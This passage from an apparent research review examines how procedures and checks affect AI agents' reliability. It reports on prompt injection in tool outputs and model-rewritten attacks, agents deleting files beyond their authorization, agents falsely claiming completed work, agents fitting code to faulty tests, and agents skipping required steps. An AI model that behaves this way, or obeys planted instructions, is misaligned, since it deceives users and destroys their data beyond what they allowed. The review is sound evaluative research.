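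Claude's false warnings could be a nuisance in practice. If one request in a hundred contained a conflict, a false-warning rate of 12.2% would produce about twelve false warnings for each real conflict. A false warning from the input check makes the model start again. For the output check, the figures show only how often the model flagged a request as conflicting with a rule, and a flag doesn't necessarily lead to a rewrite.

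Kariyappa and Suh also tested the checks on ordinary requests with no conflict, which few tests of procedures include. Gemma answered 98.4% of these requests correctly without a check, 97.9% with the input check and 98.3% with the output check. So the same procedure that prevented most failures at conflicts did not improve accuracy on ordinary requests. This is consistent with procedures helping only at traps, but a model that already succeeds 98.4% of the time has almost no room to improve. The checks also increased the median response time on ordinary requests, from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with the input check and 69.4 with the output check.

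Most of these tests require a single answer and no tools. The exception is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks while some tool outputs contain an attacker's instructions. Both checks reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemma from 3.69% to zero without lowering its success on the tasks. The checks could make little difference for Claude or GPT-5.3, because the attacks almost never worked on them even without a check.

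Deliberate attackers were harder to stop. Kariyappa and Suh had another model rewrite each attack up to eight times, using feedback on whether the last version worked. The input check reduced successful attacks by 45% on GPT-5.3 and 56% on Gemma, while the output check reduced them by 30% and 49%. Both checks helped Claude less. The generic warning barely changed GPT-5.3's results and made Claude's worse.

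The input check had detected a conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model followed the attacker's instruction despite a warning. Where a mistake would be serious, it may therefore be safer for the software to block the action than to warn the model and let it try again.

### Stricter rules and warnings

A developer may not need a procedure if a clearer rule works nearly as well. McCauley and colleagues tested this by strengthening the system prompt in two steps. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, stating the rule plainly produced 78.3% compliance on average. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%.

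The next version also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, and the average fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. The prescribed refusal is a small procedure, but the lower scores don't show that adding it made models break the original rule more often, because passing now required both obeying that rule and giving the exact refusal.

To test how the model handled instructions planted in tool outputs, the experimenters first added a brief warning not to trust such text, then a detailed one. The score is the share of tests in which the model ignored the planted instruction.

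| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 68.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

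Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite scored almost the same without a warning, but the detailed warning raised Grok's score by 58 points and Nova's by less than four. A warning seems to help a model that can separate data from instructions but doesn't do so by default. It was unnecessary for Claude Opus 4.6, and Qwen 3 235B couldn't use it. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's low score without a warning whether adding one will help.

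Models could score well by refusing to do anything, so McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 of the passing responses to planted instructions. They judged that 79.0% fully completed the user's original task and another 16.8% substantially completed it, so most did not pass by refusing to act.

Moving a rule can also help, without adding any text. When Laddha and colleagues put the policy after the competing line, the share of cases in which the model followed the policy rose by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. The same tendency to follow later text would help an attacker whose instruction comes last, so this is a weak defence on its own.

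### Doing more than the user asked

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of overreach in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have passed it.

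The benchmark counts an action as overreach if the user didn't authorize it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. For each scenario, Qu and colleagues listed forbidden outcomes in advance, such as deleting the settings file. A program then examined the agent's commands, its internal tool calls and the files before and after the run.

The researchers designed every scenario to tempt the agent to overstep. They scripted cautious, moderate and overeager versions of each run, and kept a scenario only if the overeager version caused forbidden outcomes that the cautious one avoided. The results therefore show how agents behave when tempted, but don't estimate how often they overstep in daily use.

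Qu and colleagues tested the effect of stating limits by writing two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios. The versions were identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the user had authorized. The researchers ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it | p-value |
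|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) | 0.0002 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) | 0.035 |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% that the abstract reports for Claude Code is therefore correct, but it comes from GLM-4.6, another company's model running in Anthropic's harness. With Anthropic's own model, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The rise with GLM-4.6 is also statistically significant. Thirteen scenarios went wrong only without the statement, and none went wrong only with it. If the statement made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)^13, or about 0.0002.

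The size of the effect is much less certain. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and Qu and colleagues call the differences they found there an upper limit. When they also varied the wording of the request, the files and the distractions across a larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6, and no test of an individual factor found a difference distinguishable from chance. Even on the small set, changing the random seed lowered MiniMax-M2.7's rate of overreach without the statement from 21.1% of scenarios to 6.6%.

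Some of the recorded overreach may not be real. A person reviewed a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of the runs the program had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. The program missed no genuine cases in the sample.

### Why the scope statement isn't a procedure

The scope statement lists what the user has authorized, which gives the agent information and perhaps a rule. It contains no instructions to compare each action with that list, to look inside a file before deleting it or to ask when something is unclear. The experiment therefore shows that agents overreach less when they know their limits, at least in some scenarios, but gives no direct evidence that a procedure for checking authority would help.

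The statement may well work as a procedure in practice, because a list of permitted actions leads the agent to check against it. But the agent makes that check without being told to, so what it needed was the list. An instruction such as "check that you are authorized" would not provide the list and might achieve much less.

Qu and colleagues saw stating the limits explicitly as a flaw in the obvious way to build the benchmark, because an agent can match its actions to the text without inferring what the user wants. The same result is good for developers, because limits are easy to state and an agent that simply follows them does what developers need. But people can't list every file an agent should leave alone, and they are most likely to omit the ones they have forgotten.

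A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the same scenarios with the scope statement, with a checking procedure, with both, and with neither. If the procedure helped even without the statement, agents would have been failing to consider what they could already infer. If it helped only alongside the statement, they would need the information first. The forbidden-shortcut prompts at PagerDuty can't be used to separate the explanations either, because the agent had access to the company's standards in every version.

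### Stopping to ask

The larger part of Qu and colleagues' study compares four harnesses on 500 scenarios. Three let the agent continue fairly freely, while the fourth, OpenHands, asks before continuing.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
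| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The middle three columns give the share of runs with overreach. The same Claude model overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Avoiding overreach doesn't seem to have prevented useful work, because OpenHands also had the highest completion rate. However, its overreach figures leave out runs that timed out.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more than the model and attribute the difference to how each harness handles permission. The table fits the first claim well, at least for Claude, but the second is less secure because the harnesses also have different prompts and tools. Elsewhere in the paper, Qu and colleagues also say that they tested agents with the permission gate disabled. To show that asking for permission helps, they would have to compare results with the gate on and off within one harness.

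If asking does explain the difference, it is a promising procedure because the agent only has to notice that it is unsure, rather than know its limits in advance. The user then supplies the missing information. But agents don't reliably notice when they should be unsure. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, the replies almost never mentioned that two instructions conflicted.

McMillan's data also suggest that agents ask questions for reasons other than conflicting instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no code, and usually asked a question instead, in 20 of 50 sessions with no configuration file, 11 of 50 with an ordinary file, and 7 of 50 with files that contained conflicting instructions. The numbers are small and the last group differed in other ways too, but nothing in these results suggests that the conflict prompted the model to ask.

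### Procedures with and without a measured effect

Separate checks for conflicting instructions are the only procedure with a clear measured effect in a comparison that supplied the same information with and without the steps. They work best when the rule is explicit, the violation is visible in the text and nobody is trying to defeat the check. There is little direct evidence about longer tasks, where an agent may act on a wrong instruction many steps before it writes anything a final check could review. Kariyappa and Suh's output check could run earlier, on each proposed action, but it would still need information about which actions the user had authorized.

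Telling a model to list conflicting instructions and apply them in order of priority could plausibly help if it doesn't already reason this way. The effort results support the reasoning itself, but none of these studies compared it with a written procedure. It is also plausible that asking before an unclear or destructive action helps, mainly because of the large difference between OpenHands and the other harnesses.

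Developers most often have in mind a step that makes the agent ask who may authorize an action, but this procedure has the least evidence behind it. It can't work unless the agent's instructions or tools contain the answer. McCauley and colleagues describe one way to supply the answer, which is to require the agent to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker before it carries out a user's request. The agent would then look up who has permission instead of judging whether the requester sounds authorized. In the charting example, the agent would query the approval system before installing the library, and a claim of urgency wouldn't change the result.

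## Do procedures stop agents from claiming work they did not do?

Procedures reduce false claims of completion when the software requires the agent to look at its finished work before it can say "done". Asking for progress reports or checking individual actions has reduced false claims much less.

Checking the result is enough to catch a false completion, such as a refund that the agent says it issued but didn't. If the agent skipped the required steps but still got the right answer, the answer is ungrounded, and someone has to look at a record of what the agent did to find out.

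### How often agents claim unfinished work

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the state of the environment on two benchmarks. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email, shopping and music, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Automated tests then check whether the apps' data changed as the task required, so nobody has to interpret the agent's words. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

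That figure is a share of failures, not of all runs, and it comes from a narrow group of agents. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always write "success" when they finish, and also excluded 3,120 runs that ended without a status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier. The rate ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder.

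The other benchmark, τ²-bench, is the successor to τ-bench and includes newer models. Eight of them failed 1,730 of 9,876 customer-service conversations.

| Domain | Failed conversations | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Across the three domains, the share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it often used that reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

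The measure on τ²-bench is looser than the one on AppWorld. A program searched each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed". Human labels agreed with the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200, so the phrases identify claims well. But an agent might truthfully report a refund and still fail the task because it overlooked a second request. Some claims counted as false because the task failed are therefore accurate about the action the agent mentioned.

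The telecom agents may have made fewer false claims because the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. This check would have revealed otherwise hidden errors, as an error message does for a coding agent. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain with such a check and had just 15 false completions.

When agents failed a task, they were more likely to claim success if the task was easier. On AppWorld, they claimed success in 88.2% of failures at the lowest level of difficulty, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Easy tasks don't necessarily produce more false claims overall, since agents presumably fail fewer of them.

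False claims of completed work blur the line between routine tasks and traps, because the trap comes at the end of otherwise routine work. The obvious reading of a request to add songs to a playlist is the right one. But if the agent finds the songs and never adds them, reporting success is still the natural next step, and the agent gets no error message.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team gave agents built on twelve models a routine task, reviewing a set of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

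The team also tested a procedure that required the agent to delegate the reading to subagents. This raised the share of files read but did not make the reports on unfinished work much more honest. A large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

A single developer's experiment with browser agents suggests that whether an agent reports a failure depends on the type of failure. The developer ran two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on each of four simple web tasks and checked the page after every run. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success. Five more ran out of steps, and no run ended with the agent saying that it couldn't do the task. But when the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. That failure was obvious because the login page had reappeared.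 Nobody has replicated these results, and the developer found several mistakes in the test software, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

### Checking the claim with another model

A developer might have a second model read the conversation and decide whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five models as judges on a sample of about 200 false completions and real successes from τ²-bench. Each judge's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false completion as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

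| Judge | Full conversation | With a checklist | Reviewing turn by turn | Final message removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.554 |

The checklist and the turn-by-turn review are procedures for the judge, and neither helped on average. Removing the agent's final message did slightly better, but with this sample size, most of the differences between columns could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.632 when given the full task specification, so missing information about the goal doesn't explain the low scores.

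Advani argues that judges take confident language as evidence of success. Among conversations in which the agent had failed, three of the judges rated those that ended with a claim of success as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The parallel result on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54, is much less informative than Advani suggests. The test compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task with runs in which it admitted failure, so every run was a failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and a perfect judge would have said no every time and scored 0.5.

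A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of past conversations did better than the judges on τ²-bench, with a score of about 0.83. If a team reviews the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, it finds 72% of the false completions using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. But half of the conversations the classifier flags are fine, and its score drops below 0.70 when it moves between airline and retail conversations. It is therefore useful for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it can't replace human review.

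A model that checks each task before the harness accepts it can still catch many false claims. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) added such a verifier to an agent that handled retail requests. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. With the verifier, the harness accepted false claims in 20.96% of episodes, compared with 58.30% for an agent in a minimal harness.

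Nearly all of that improvement came from the rejections. Without them, the same runs would have had a rate of 57.21%, so the agent itself had hardly improved. Even among the 130 episodes that the verifier accepted, 54 were wrong. A company would have to handle the rejected requests some other way, including the 16 that the agent had already completed correctly.

### Making the agent look before it claims

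The best controlled test of verification before finishing comes from *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026). Agents wrote code to build a 3D mechanical part, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, from a written specification. Software measured each part and compared it with the specification. A part can build without errors and look right on screen even though its holes are in the wrong place.

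Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, attempted 13 tasks three times each, for 156 attempts per set-up. In the simplest set-up, the agent wrote the code once and received no measurements. Agents claimed completion in 98% of these attempts and succeeded in 64%. In 22 attempts, the agent claimed completion and the part was valid but failed at least one requirement, which Rodrigues and colleagues call a silent failure.

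In another set-up, the software ran the agent's code and returned measurements of the part. It didn't report whether the part passed, so the agent itself had to compare the measurements with the specification. If the agent submitted new code with the word "DONE", the software didn't accept the claim until the agent had seen measurements of that version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156, and 78% of attempts succeeded.

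That improvement could have come from the measurements alone. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore ran the same agents with the same measurements but did not require them to see the measurements before claiming completion. This version had 14 silent failures, and only 68% of its completion claims were true, compared with 96% with the requirement.

The drop from 14 silent failures to 5 is weaker evidence than the rise in true claims. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 even if all the attempts are treated as independent, though they came from only 13 tasks. The share of claims that were true rose much more, from 68% to 96%, because it also reflects claims of success for code that produced no valid part. Those claims aren't silent failures, since the fault shows as soon as someone tries to use the part. The requirement therefore seems to have worked largely by stopping agents from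 declaring success on code they had never seen run.

The measurements were reliable. A mechanical engineer graded a sample of parts without seeing the software's verdicts. Excluding one task with an ambiguous specification, the engineer's grades overturned 3 of 18 silent failures.

This is an enforced procedure because the software produced the evidence itself and made sure it described the final version, instead of only demanding another report. The agent needed no new facts about the task. It only had to compare the evidence with the specification it already had.

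The experiment also tested a separate checker: one copy of the model planned the part, another wrote the code and a third reviewed the same kind of measurements. This arrangement had 4 silent failures, about as few as the single agent with the requirement, but it succeeded on only 62% of attempts, compared with 78% for the single agent. On these tasks, access to the measurements mattered more than having a separate reviewer.

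It isn't clear how well the method would work on products that can't be measured so exactly. Software can read off a part's dimensions, but a person or another model would have to judge whether a legal summary or a redesigned web page meets its requirements, and using a model would bring back the problems of model judges.

### Why checking each action isn't enough

An agent can carry out every action successfully and still fail the task. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with robots.

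Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, controlled robot arms in 30 simulated tasks, such as standing up a row of dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The test software judged the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects and didn't show the agent the result. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

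The agents often had evidence that their claims were false. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the last camera images from 23 tasks where the outcome was visible. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, even though Codex runs on the same model. In one episode, Codex noted that a domino had fallen and still declared the task complete. The fresh copy may have done better than Advani's judges because it saw images of the outcome instead of a conversation full of confident statements.

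The researchers then added automatic checks after each attempt to grasp or place an object. One version told the agent when an action had failed, and another also retried it. Each version ran for 60 episodes, so the percentages are based on small numbers of failures.

| Checks on actions | Success | Failed episodes | Failures claimed as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
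| Report failed actions | 73.3% | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The share of failures that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but the number of false claims barely changed, going from 14 to 13 to 15. With retries, the share fell only because the agent failed more often, and only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the checks prevented false claims.

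The checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of cases. Their main limitation is that each one covered a single action. For example, every domino can be upright where the agent meant to put it, but the gaps between them can be too wide for the row to topple. Checking individual actions also can't reveal that the agent skipped one. Checking the whole task requires comparing the final arrangement with the original request.

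Coding agents make the same kind of mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the untrue statements it classified in agents' reports overstated what the work had accomplished. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the user had asked it to update a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). That pull request tracked a different branch in a different copy of the repository, so the push did not update it.

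This agent needed to open the pull request and look. A procedure requiring it to run the tests before reporting would not have helped, because it had run them. Gao (2026) found in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* that coding agents could report the facts of a check correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In another of Gao's experiments, all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts. Written notes and skills gave no consistent overall advantage.

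### Reporting progress along the way

Some harnesses ask the agent for its current stage and use the answer to decide whether to continue. Regular reports might also prevent false completions by keeping the agent aware of what remains. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested the accuracy of such reports in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. They told agents on τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program determined the correct label from the state of the environment. Until the agent changed something, the program accepted either of the first two labels, because the environment looks the same in both stages.

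Four of the eleven models tested on the full set of telecom tasks almost never gave the label. Among the rest, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. In most of their mid-task errors, they named a stage they had already passed. The five models that did worst mid-task claimed completion too early in only 10% to 18% of their wrong labels.

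Newer models made a different mistake. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers ignored a formatting fault that made all its labels invalid. After the task was complete, it gave the right label only 48.1% of the time, and every time it was wrong, it labeled the finished task as unfinished. This mistake could waste time, but it wouldn't leave a customer believing that a missing refund had arrived.

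Wang and colleagues also wrote twelve scripted scenarios to test remedies. A reminder to report raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points, while the gap in accuracy between unfinished and finished stages was 29 to 89 points for six of the seven original models. Telling the model which stage it was in didn't generally close the gap. In many of the failures, the model gave no report or made a tool call when a report was due, so it didn't follow the reporting instruction, but it didn't give a false account of its work.

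When the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate of false completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to being done. Some of these claims may be misunderstandings, because an agent whose last step now belongs to another system could reasonably say that its own part is finished. Specifying whether "completed" refers to the whole task or only the agent's share might prevent them.

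Requiring agents to report their stage can also reduce how many tasks they complete. In a separate test with eight models, the completion rate was 13.0 points lower with a harness that relied on stage labels than with one that stopped when the agent made no more tool calls. The label-based harness stopped whenever a label was missing, which ended 22.7% of its runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The agents in the two versions had different instructions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

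### Telling agents not to cheat, and asking what they did

Sometimes the agent can't complete the task honestly. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 of 60 such problems by fitting its code to the faulty test. When Ghosh added one sentence telling it not to do this, the number fell to 1. Its success on the original, solvable problems didn't change.

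This is one of the largest effects of any instruction on misreported work, and it came from a bare rule. Without the rule, the agent had a test to pass but didn't know whether passing it mattered more than solving the problem. The rule supplied that information, much as the scope statement in Qu and colleagues' experiment specified which actions the user had authorized.

Asking for a report also had a large effect. After each run in which a model had cheated, Ghosh asked it for a final report on what it had changed and what the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the cheating. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 accounted for 52 of the 55 runs. Before the request, they had not mentioned the cheating in any of those runs, and in most they had written nothing to the user.

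So these agents concealed nothing when asked, but a harness without such a question would have recorded a pass. An open question about what the user should know is easy to add, but it can only reveal problems that the agent has noticed. An agent that mistakenly believes it updated the pull request will report that it did.

### Right answers without the required steps

The main experiment on ungrounded answers compares an advisory procedure with an enforced one. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials on SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods or checking the identity of a corporate customer. In the advisory condition, the agent received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the enforced condition, a server released the same procedure one step at a time, giving the next step only after the agent had reported the output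 of the last.

The study used four open-weight models and 13 types of procedure, and each model attempted each task once per condition. The main results cover 12 of the 13, because one had too many branches for the measure of adherence. A run counts as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for that task. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that were both correct and adherent. An answer counts as ungrounded if it was correct but the run wasn't adherent, so

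raw accuracy = grounded accuracy + rate of ungrounded answers.

| Model | Adherent runs: whole procedure | Adherent runs: step by step | Grounded accuracy: whole procedure | Grounded accuracy: step by step | Change in ungrounded answers | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | −4.2 points | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.9 points | −2.5 points |
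| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −1.9 points | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −2.1 points | −3.8 points |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 2.1% to 4.5% of runs ended in an ungrounded answer, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% when the procedure was delivered one step at a time. The problem was much worse in the procedure for checking corporate customers, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. Step-by-step delivery reduced that share to between 0% and 8%.

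Ministral, the small model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. But its rate of ungrounded answers fell by 4.2 points, so its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The procedure mainly changed how the model reached its correct answers and may not have given it many more of them.

The three larger models each lost a statistically significant 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to shortcuts that disappeared without being replaced. That explanation fits DeepSeek, whose grounded accuracy hardly changed, better than it fits GLM, where 2.9 of the 4.7 points lost came from answers that had followed the procedure. But GLM's result is less certain than it looks, because its grounded accuracy rises by 0.8 points if each type of procedure is weighted equally instead of each run.

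The losses were mostly in procedures with branches, where an agent may need to know what comes later to choose correctly now. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points on classifying videos and rose by 39.8 points on detecting falsified traffic, where agents had often skipped steps. The losses are consistent with Dennis and colleagues' customer-service experiment, in which a capable model did better when it could see the whole flowchart. Giving agents one step at a time also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

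### How much of the improvement comes from the design

Ungrounded answers nearly disappeared partly because the software withheld later instructions until the agent had reported the earlier steps. An agent given the whole procedure at once can read the rule for the final decision, guess the answer from the customer's details and stop. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the agents became more conscientious. Agents given one step at a time could still have invented a step's output without calling its tool, but they rarely skipped most of the tools.

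The adherence measure is also generous, because an agent can skip half of the expected tools and still count as adherent. The improvement holds for any threshold between 30% and 70% of the tools, but when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence fell with step-by-step delivery from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Step-by-step delivery seems to have prevented agents from skipping most of a procedure, but may not have stopped capable models from missing individual steps.

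The stricter result isn't reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task requires. For some branching procedures, Schabert and Peters had to infer the list from successful runs. A list inferred from runs with the whole prompt makes step-by-step delivery look worse, and one inferred from step-by-step runs makes it look better. They could make the list independently for only two of the twelve procedures. The drop in ungrounded answers held for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the capable models it depended on the definition.

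The comparison also changed more than the order of the steps. The step-by-step agents received shorter instructions at each turn, couldn't look ahead, and got extra guidance, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. The researchers had also corrected faults in the procedures by studying step-by-step runs on the same tasks, which may have favoured the step-by-step agents. They propose a fairer test in which the agent receives the procedure in pieces but can ask for any piece at any time. That would show whether the shorter instructions or the enforced order caused the difference in results.

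Writing a procedure more clearly can make an agent more accurate but less likely to follow it. In a preliminary test, Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures with explicit thresholds, tool names and words such as "MUST". DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 82.6%, but the ungrounded share of its correct answers also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They think the clearer text let the model infer answers without calling the tools.

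Whether that matters depends on what the steps are for. If they exist only to produce the right answer, a capable model with the whole procedure in its prompt is cheaper and slightly more accurate. But a bank checks corporate customers because a fraudulent company can look legitimate in its application. An agent that skips the checks will be right about the honest companies it approves but will have no way to notice a fraudulent one.

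## What changes when nobody is watching the run?

When nobody watches a run, the agent's mistakes take effect before anyone can correct them. Supervisors prevent some of the harm, but less than one might expect. There is little evidence on how well a procedure can replace them.

A person watching an agent answers its questions, such as which of two orders the customer wants to return, and approves or refuses steps it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. They also notice when the agent's report doesn't match the result. A procedure can remind the agent to ask, but in an unattended run nobody answers, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop, skip the step or use its own judgement.

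### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from an error, it completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time.

Real agents often recover, for instance by reading an error message and trying again. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, then

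probability of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half its errors completes a 100-step run about 61% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes the run about 90% of the time. These estimates are simplified, because one misunderstanding can cause many errors and some errors can't be repaired.

Recovery also changes which errors matter most. Suppose an agent makes a visible error in 1% of steps and repairs 95% of them, and makes a hidden error in 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Over 100 steps, it leaves an average of 0.05 visible errors and 0.1 hidden errors unrepaired. The hidden errors are a tenth as common but cause about twice as many failures. As agents get better at recovering, a larger share of the failures in long runs should therefore come from traps.

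### Repeated attempts at business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability*, by Li and colleagues, provides some evidence on recovery from errors. On Thinkingbox, its set of business tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.4 tool calls and 1.7 tool errors per attempt, so about one call in six went wrong. If errors occurred at random and any error made the whole attempt fail, the model would have succeeded about 16% of the time. It succeeded 66.5% of the time, so it probably recovered from many of its errors. Otherwise, nearly all the errors must have occurred in the failed attempts, at about five in each.

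Each agent attempted each task twenty times.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often overall than GPT-5.4 but solved far more tasks on every attempt. That could make it the better choice for unattended work, because a developer can find out which tasks it handles and give it only those. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% on every attempt. Its published score of 17.60% for repeated success is an estimate that gives partial credit for tasks it sometimes failed. Running Kimi-K3 several times would help only if a person or a reliable automatic check could identify the correct attempt.

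Li and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the failed attempts and found that, for the average model, 80% involved a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet precondition from which the agent didn't recover. That share is probably too high, because the rules check for these problems first and count an attempt here even if it also changed the wrong record. But it suggests that agents don't always fix errors they can see. A step such as "find out why a lookup failed before continuing" might help on routine tasks, though Li and colleagues didn't test one.

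A supervisor who looked only at the end of a run would miss most of the failures. In 67% of 79,853 failed attempts across twelve models, the agent had changed a record, ended without asking a question and received no error in its last tool result. Some of these agents may have reported a problem in their final message, so the runs may not all have been false completions. But in 43% of all failures, the database contained a change that the task didn't call for.

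A simulated customer answered these agents' questions and revealed some facts only when asked, but nobody reviewed the agents' actions. The agents would presumably have done worse without those answers.

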